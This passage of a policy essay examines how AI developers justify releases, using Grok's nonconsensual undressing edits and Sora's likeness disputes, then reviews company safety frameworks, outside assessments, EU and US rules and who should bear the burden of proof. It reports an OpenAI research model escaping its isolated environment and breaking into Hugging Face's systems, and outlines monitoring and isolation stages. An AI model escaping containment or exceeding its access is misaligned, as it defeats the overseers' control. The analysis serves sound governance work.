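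The argument that users are responsible is weaker. Punishing users can deter them if the police can find them and have time to pursue them, but no police force could investigate more than a small fraction of 3 million images. Any punishment also comes after the victim has been humiliated. Grok carried out each request itself and then published the result, so xAI can't fairly blame users the way a knife shop can blame a customer for a stabbing.

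The case for permissiveness doesn't cover the images that caused the outcry, because Musk's own standard applied only to imaginary adults. Someone who accepts everything he said about adult entertainment and censorship can still conclude that Grok should never have edited a stranger's holiday photograph to undress her. xAI could have refused those edits and kept the spicy mode for invented people, so the benefit it was defending didn't depend on the harm.

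### What each company could have known

OpenAI had plenty of warning about Sora. In 2024 its testers found that users could turn harmless uploads into deepfakes, and the company responded by restricting uploaded pictures of people. Jin and Toonkel report that before the 2025 launch, some employees worried about the safety of AI-generated video, even with guardrails, and others thought a social app built around engagement would hurt the company's brand. The copyright dispute was the easiest problem to foresee, since OpenAI had already written down the solution. A limited launch is a good way to find out what is harder to predict, such as how quickly people will lose interest and how many videos they will make. Sora users made far more videos per person than OpenAI expected, many for very small audiences.

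xAI had even clearer warnings. People had been using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people since 2022. The Verge's test then showed in August 2025 that Grok Imagine itself would undress a celebrity without being asked. xAI therefore had more than four months of evidence about its own product before X added the edit button.

A test before that launch would have taken little time or money. A few employees could have volunteered 100 photographs of themselves and asked Grok to put them in swimwear or underwear. If Grok had complied even 20 times, xAI would have known that a button available to hundreds of millions of users would produce such images in bulk. xAI may have run a test like this, but it published nothing comparable to OpenAI's table of results for Sora. Reuters got refusals from three rivals, which shows that the industry could build the necessary filter.

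OpenAI's filters stopped more than 98% of the test prompts for sexual videos of real people, while Grok refused only about 18% of Reuters' first set of requests, even after xAI had tightened its rules. The two tests used different requests and media, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

### The one feature to withhold

The Grok feature to withhold was the editing of real people's bodies and clothing without their consent. It did the most damage, but a reviewer who looked only for nudity would have approved it. Removing the spicy mode, the obvious target after August, would have done little to prevent the bikini pictures, because users made those with ordinary editing requests.

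xAI could have made this cut in two ways. It could have left out the button and stopped Grok from answering editing requests under other people's posts. This needs no judgment about what counts as revealing, so it is hard to get around, and it would have ended the public humiliation on X. But a determined user could still have saved a photograph and uploaded it to the Grok app. Alternatively, xAI could have required proof of consent before Grok altered anyone's body or clothes, much as Sora required a recording. That would have covered the app too, at the price of some harmless fun, such as dressing a grandfather as an astronaut without first asking him to record himself. Users could still have edited landscapes, products and cartoons, and generated invented people, from the first day.

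CCDH didn't trace the original photographs, so nobody can say what share of the 3 million images such a rule would have prevented. It would have prevented nearly all the images of real people who had not consented, and those images did the most to justify the outcry. The European Union's later ban on nudification apps targets much the same capability.

For Sora, the equivalent was generating recognizable people and characters without permission from the people themselves, their estates or the characters' owners. OpenAI already had a consent system for living users. If it had applied and enforced the same default for dead people and fictional characters, it would have avoided the disputes over King and Homer Simpson. It would also have avoided the dispute over Cranston if the enforcement had worked. The app might have been less popular, since famous faces were part of its appeal. Users could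 still have put themselves and their friends into scenes, which OpenAI considered the best reason to open the app.

This cut would not have addressed Gregory's complaint, because a realistic video of an invented soldier in a real war uses nobody's likeness and viewers may still believe it. To prevent that harm, OpenAI would have had to withhold photorealism, perhaps by offering only animated styles at first. Friends could still have made each other laugh with cartoons, but filmmakers would have lost much of what they wanted from Sora.

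## Who checks the claim and what the rules require

No outside body had to agree before OpenAI opened Sora to the public or X added Grok's edit button. Developers have since let more outsiders assess their systems, and lawmakers have written more rules, but nearly all of these assessments and rules concern risk. A developer can still release most capabilities without showing anyone that they will do any good.

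### What the companies' own policies ask

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group considers how capable a model is in a few dangerous fields, what severe harm could follow, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose before a release. The group can recommend release if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Benefit is not one of the considerations. OpenAI mentions cures and better-protected computer systems when it introduces the dangerous fields, but nobody has to produce evidence of either.

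A company should have to show that a product is useful if some risk remains after the safeguards are in place, because accepting a risk only makes sense in return for something. If the product is harmless, customers can reasonably be left to judge its usefulness for themselves. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept "any residual risks", but nobody has to write down the benefit expected in return. The board can reverse the decision, but the advisory group can't block it.

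Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to regular risk reports. Each report must explain whether, and if so why, Anthropic believes "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". This is the clearest requirement of its kind in the two policies, but it is a weak test of whether a single capability's benefits justify its release. Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months, not with each release, and expects to analyze similar models together. It doesn't have to name who benefits, choose a measure of benefit or compare the release with a narrower one. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it promises an extra analysis of the risks only.

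In their 2025 frameworks, Google DeepMind and Meta also based release decisions on risk. Google DeepMind planned to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before widely releasing a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels. Meta said it would not release a model it rated high-risk until it had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta praised the benefits of AI in terms too general for any result to count against them.

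These policies also leave out most of the harms associated with voice and image generators. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The hypothetical voice cloner that cost fraud victims $60 million a year would fall below that economic threshold by a factor of more than a thousand. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and handles other harms through its usage rules and separate research. A developer could therefore comply fully with its framework and still release a feature that turns photos of strangers into fake nudes.

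### When a rival releases first

Under OpenAI's framework, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that field. OpenAI wrote more bluntly in the announcement that "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

The full clause is stricter than that line suggests. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. These conditions are sensible, but they take account of what the rival already offers only when assessing harm. If a rival's model already gives attackers most of what they want, it probably gives honest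 users much of what they want too. OpenAI could then weaken its safeguards for a release that adds very little benefit, without having to check how much it adds.

The framework also uses two baselines. Its High rating for biology, which determines when OpenAI has to pay attention, measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so that threshold doesn't change as other models improve. When the advisory group decides whether the safeguards are good enough, however, it considers what rivals have released since then, and this can influence what OpenAI does next.

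Anthropic changed its position on rivals in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

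Some commitments still depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does. "Highly capable" roughly means a model that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost or that has helped double the pace of AI progress. For weaker models, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing if that were necessary for safety.

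Anthropic's policy makes it harder for the company to quietly use the excuse that "others are doing it". If Anthropic judges the industry's total risk to be high but justifies going ahead partly because the risk it adds is small, it must describe its competitors, analyze the benefits of going ahead and report what it has done to press for regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and one designated officer can approve it.

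The benefits Anthropic lists for this analysis include its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Those may be real, but they come from Anthropic staying at the frontier, so they would support almost any release that kept it there. As with the similar package argument, a reviewer should ask whether the safety research would still happen if Anthropic left out this feature.

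### OpenAI's reviews and safety cases

In July 2026 a research model that OpenAI was testing escaped its isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI tightened its procedures afterward and described them on November 18 in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now passes through three stages, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report:

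| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work | The model's own training, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | The model's own training, filters and later investigation of misuse |

At OpenAI, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. For its most capable models, it also arranges outside testing before launch and reviews the monitoring alerts raised while employees were using them.

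The middle stage, when employees use the model for real work, would also be a good time to test benefits. OpenAI could give some employees the new model and others the old one, then compare how much they finish. Staff at an AI company aren't typical customers, but the result would be better evidence than a demonstration. Nothing in the published description suggests that the review requires this comparison.

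OpenAI also wants to base these decisions on safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, defines them as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk", like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict. Even a perfect safety case could show only that a risk is small, not whether the capability is worth that risk.

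In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for hacking. Who applies the rules inside OpenAI is partly in dispute. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In both accounts, separate senior staff are responsible for biology and for cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety.

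### What outside assessors get to see

Outside assessors now see much more than they did a few years ago. For a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

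In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account. METR disclosed this condition at the top of its post. Readers can't rule out that OpenAI changed the findings, although the condition doesn't show that it did. A developer that wants people to trust an outside review shouldn't require approval from its communications staff.

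OpenAI's newer program is somewhat better on this point. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work on-site. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The program has procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

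Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of its risk reports can't have a financial interest in the company and shouldn't depend on AI developers' goodwill to survive. Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. But a review is mandatory only when the trust requests one, or when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk.

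None of these programs makes anyone outside the company responsible for examining benefit claims. OpenAI's embedded assessors look at the model's behavior, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic's reviewers consider whether the report has enough information, how strong its reasoning is and how to reduce the risks. They may also disagree with any of its "key claims", which could include the claim that benefits justify the risks, but assessing that claim would take different skills. A speech therapist or a health economist would be better able than an expert in deceptive AI to judge whether a cloned voice helps a patient more than a stock one.

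### How the European code treats acceptable risk

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a developer identifies the systemic risks of its model, meaning large-scale risks that come from the most capable models. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the developer sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, using measurable tiers usually based on what the model can do. It adds a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that work less well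 than expected. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead, which may mean restricting, delaying or withdrawing the model.

Suppose a company decides to accept a model that raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by up to 5 percentage points (the numbers here are invented). Its tests show an increase of 4 points, but could be wrong by 2. The model would pass without a safety margin, but with one the company has to treat the true figure as possibly 6 and improve the safeguards before the model can pass. The code requires the company to do this calculation and explain it to the EU's AI Office, but lets the company propose the 5-point limit.

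In its report to the AI Office, the developer must also give its reasons for proceeding and describe foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. This is useful because it is close to a stopping rule. But the test is again about risk, so a developer doesn't have to show that a model will help anyone. A voice cloner would probably not count as a systemic risk.

The company frameworks and the laws have shaped each other. GovAI says the frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York. OpenAI now has a governance document that explains how its practices fit the European and Californian rules. The frameworks' influence may be one reason the laws require so little information about benefits, since the frameworks mostly didn't require it either.

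### A European ban on one capability

The EU, by contrast, banned AI tools that undress people. The ban is part of an amendment to the AI Act that has been in force since July 2026, and it applies from December 2, about 11 months after the Grok episode. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Lawmakers treated the harm as a limit rather than asking developers to weigh customers' enjoyment against victims' distress, and they drew that limit narrowly enough to leave most image generation unaffected. Outside the provisions on children, the ban applies only if the image shows an identifiable person, is intimate or sexually explicit, and the person has not consented. An artist can still generate a nude of an invented adult, an adult can make intimate pictures of herself, and a travel company can put an imaginary family on a beach.

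General-purpose tools are harder to regulate because, without safeguards, almost any good image editor could remove clothing from photos. The EU therefore bans products made for this purpose but lets providers keep selling general image editors if they take reasonable measures to prevent such images. This makes providers responsible for the safeguards while keeping photo editing available to everyone else.

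Regulators and courts will have to decide what counts as reasonable. Grok's record in the Reuters tests would be very hard to defend. Whether filters as strong as Sora's are good enough may depend on how many people try to get around them and how quickly the company responds to victims.

Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis, and some of those may not be explicit enough for the narrowly worded ban to apply. A broader rule against altering anyone's clothes would have protected more women, but it would also have prohibited the picture of the grandfather in an astronaut suit. The ban shows that a legislature can prohibit one capability without rejecting the models behind it, which is more evidence against the package argument.

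### Testing before release in the United States

American law mostly requires developers to publish information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report listing its intended uses and summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks, but they don't need the state's approval. The list of intended uses is the closest the law comes to requiring a benefit claim, and a developer could simply list "writing software" without any evidence that the software gets better.

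The best-known federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced models before release, and a developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill only requires developers to take part, so one whose model did badly on the tests could still release it unless Congress later added a power to block it.

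The main criticism of such proposals is that an evaluator can't hold a model back without the power to block its release. That is true when a company is determined to launch, since it can ignore an unwelcome finding, but a finding can influence other companies. Large customers may refuse to buy a model that failed a government test, and a company that released it anyway would have a hard time in court if the predicted harm occurred. These pressures work only if the evaluator can publish its findings before the launch and without the developer's approval.

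An evaluator with the power to block releases could misuse it or be slow. One compromise would let the evaluator delay a release for a short fixed period, such as 30 days, and require it to give public reasons and get a court's agreement for a longer delay. A 30-day delay would matter for open weights, which nobody can recall after release, and would do much less harm than a refusal if the evaluator were wrong.

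The federal government has already restricted models without any such law. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to approved partners, and it briefly forced Anthropic to suspend two models. So the practical choice may be between a power with published criteria and one that officials use informally, without having to explain their decisions.

OpenAI supports a larger public role, at least in principle. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that would conduct evaluations before release and support independent assessments. The company has also proposed shared thresholds for increasingly capable models, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal doesn't settle where the thresholds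 would be or how developers would pass them. It also concerns safeguards, so a developer could pass every threshold without evidence of benefit.

### Who should have to prove it

Who has the burden of proof matters mainly when the evidence is unclear. In those cases, the developer keeps the capability in-house if it must prove that a release is worthwhile, but releases it if a regulator must prove that it isn't.

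Suppose reviewers can't reach a verdict on 30 proposed releases. Unknown to them, 24 would each produce a gain of $5 million, and six would each cause a loss of $30 million. Releasing all 30 would gain $120 million and lose $180 million, a net loss of $60 million, so the burden of proof should be on the developer. If developers could withdraw each harmful release after it had caused only $10 million in losses, releasing all 30 would produce a net gain of $60 million, and the burden should be on the regulator. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that no single rule suits every release. The developer's burden should be heavier for open weights than for a service, and heavier when withdrawal would come too late to help the victims.

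The best reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence. OpenAI knows how often its filters fail and what people do with its products, while a regulator would have to ask. Developers also collect the revenue, while much of the harm falls on people who never agreed to it. Drug companies must already provide evidence of benefit before they can sell a drug. Anthropic takes a similar view in its recommendations to the industry. It asks frontier developers to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide whether such arguments are adequate.

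Delay is the most obvious objection. Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a report, more than twice as long as the whole limited stage for Google's Argon. If every new feature needed a month's review, a company that updates its products weekly would have to stop or bundle its changes, and bundling would make each change harder to judge. Patients and other users would bear some of the harm from the delay. A regulator can reduce that harm by exempting small changes and by letting a release proceed if the regulator misses its own deadline.

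A large company could also meet a heavy burden of proof more easily than its smaller competitors. An assessment as expensive as Gryphon's study of virus research could cost more than a start-up's budget. Such a requirement would then protect the largest developers from competition. Anthropic suggests letting one analysis cover a broad category of models and sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. A regulator could also publish its own assessment of a common capability, such as voice cloning, and let small companies rely on it.

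Officials who can refuse a release can also favor companies they like or demand changes that have nothing to do with safety. An image generator that can produce satire of a president is an obvious target. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would make such abuse harder but wouldn't prevent it. Limiting the regulator to narrow capabilities would also help, because power over consent for cloned voices gives officials less leverage than a general power over models.

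The hardest objection to answer is that requiring proof of benefits excludes uses no one has thought of yet. When ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI could not have listed most of its later uses. A strict requirement would favor tools with one obvious purpose over tools that people can adapt. This objection supports letting some people experiment, but it doesn't justify giving a capability to everyone at once. A developer could run a limited release with the stated purpose of discovering new uses, then report what users found.

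### A record that a regulator could require

A regulator could start by requiring the developer to file a short public record before releasing a capability that poses a serious risk to other people. This would be a much lighter requirement than a license. The record would have five entries. The example is an invented voice cloner that a company offers through clinics.

| Entry | What the developer writes | Example |
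|---|---|---|
| Claim | Who will benefit, by how much, by when and compared with what | After six months, patients who lose their speech hold 20% more conversations a week than patients with a stock voice |
| Measure | Who will collect the evidence, and what result would count against the claim | Clinics compare 200 patients, half with each kind of voice; a gain below 10% counts against it |
| Narrower option | A more limited release or tool that might provide most of the benefit, and why it isn't enough | Recorded phrases, which let patients say only what they recorded in advance |
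| Stopping rule | What would make the developer pause or withdraw the capability | Ten or more unauthorized copies in an audit of 3,000 |
| Review date | When the developer will publish the results and decide what to do next | December 1, 2027 |

The entry on the narrower option would probably change the most decisions. xAI would have had to explain why Grok needed to edit strangers' photographs when it could have offered the same tools for landscapes and invented people. Altman's six-month promise for Sora already included a claim, a deadline and a consequence, so OpenAI would only have had to specify which users it would ask and when it would publish their answers.

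The regulator would check that each entry was specific enough to be proven false, but would not have to agree that the benefit justified the risk. This would keep the review short and give officials less room to impose their own preferences. For capabilities below the safety frameworks' thresholds, such as voice cloning, the developer would also have to attach an estimate of the added harm, because no other document would contain one.

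A company could still fill in the form with modest claims it was sure to meet. Publishing the record would limit this, since a company that promised the regulator a 2% improvement and investors a much larger one would have to explain the difference. Journalists, competitors and patients' groups could also compare the record with the results.

Missing the review date needs to have a consequence, such as returning access to the previous stage until the developer files its results. This works for a service but not for open weights, which can't be recalled once published. A developer that plans to publish weights would therefore have to test its claim during an earlier, controlled stage and file the results before release.
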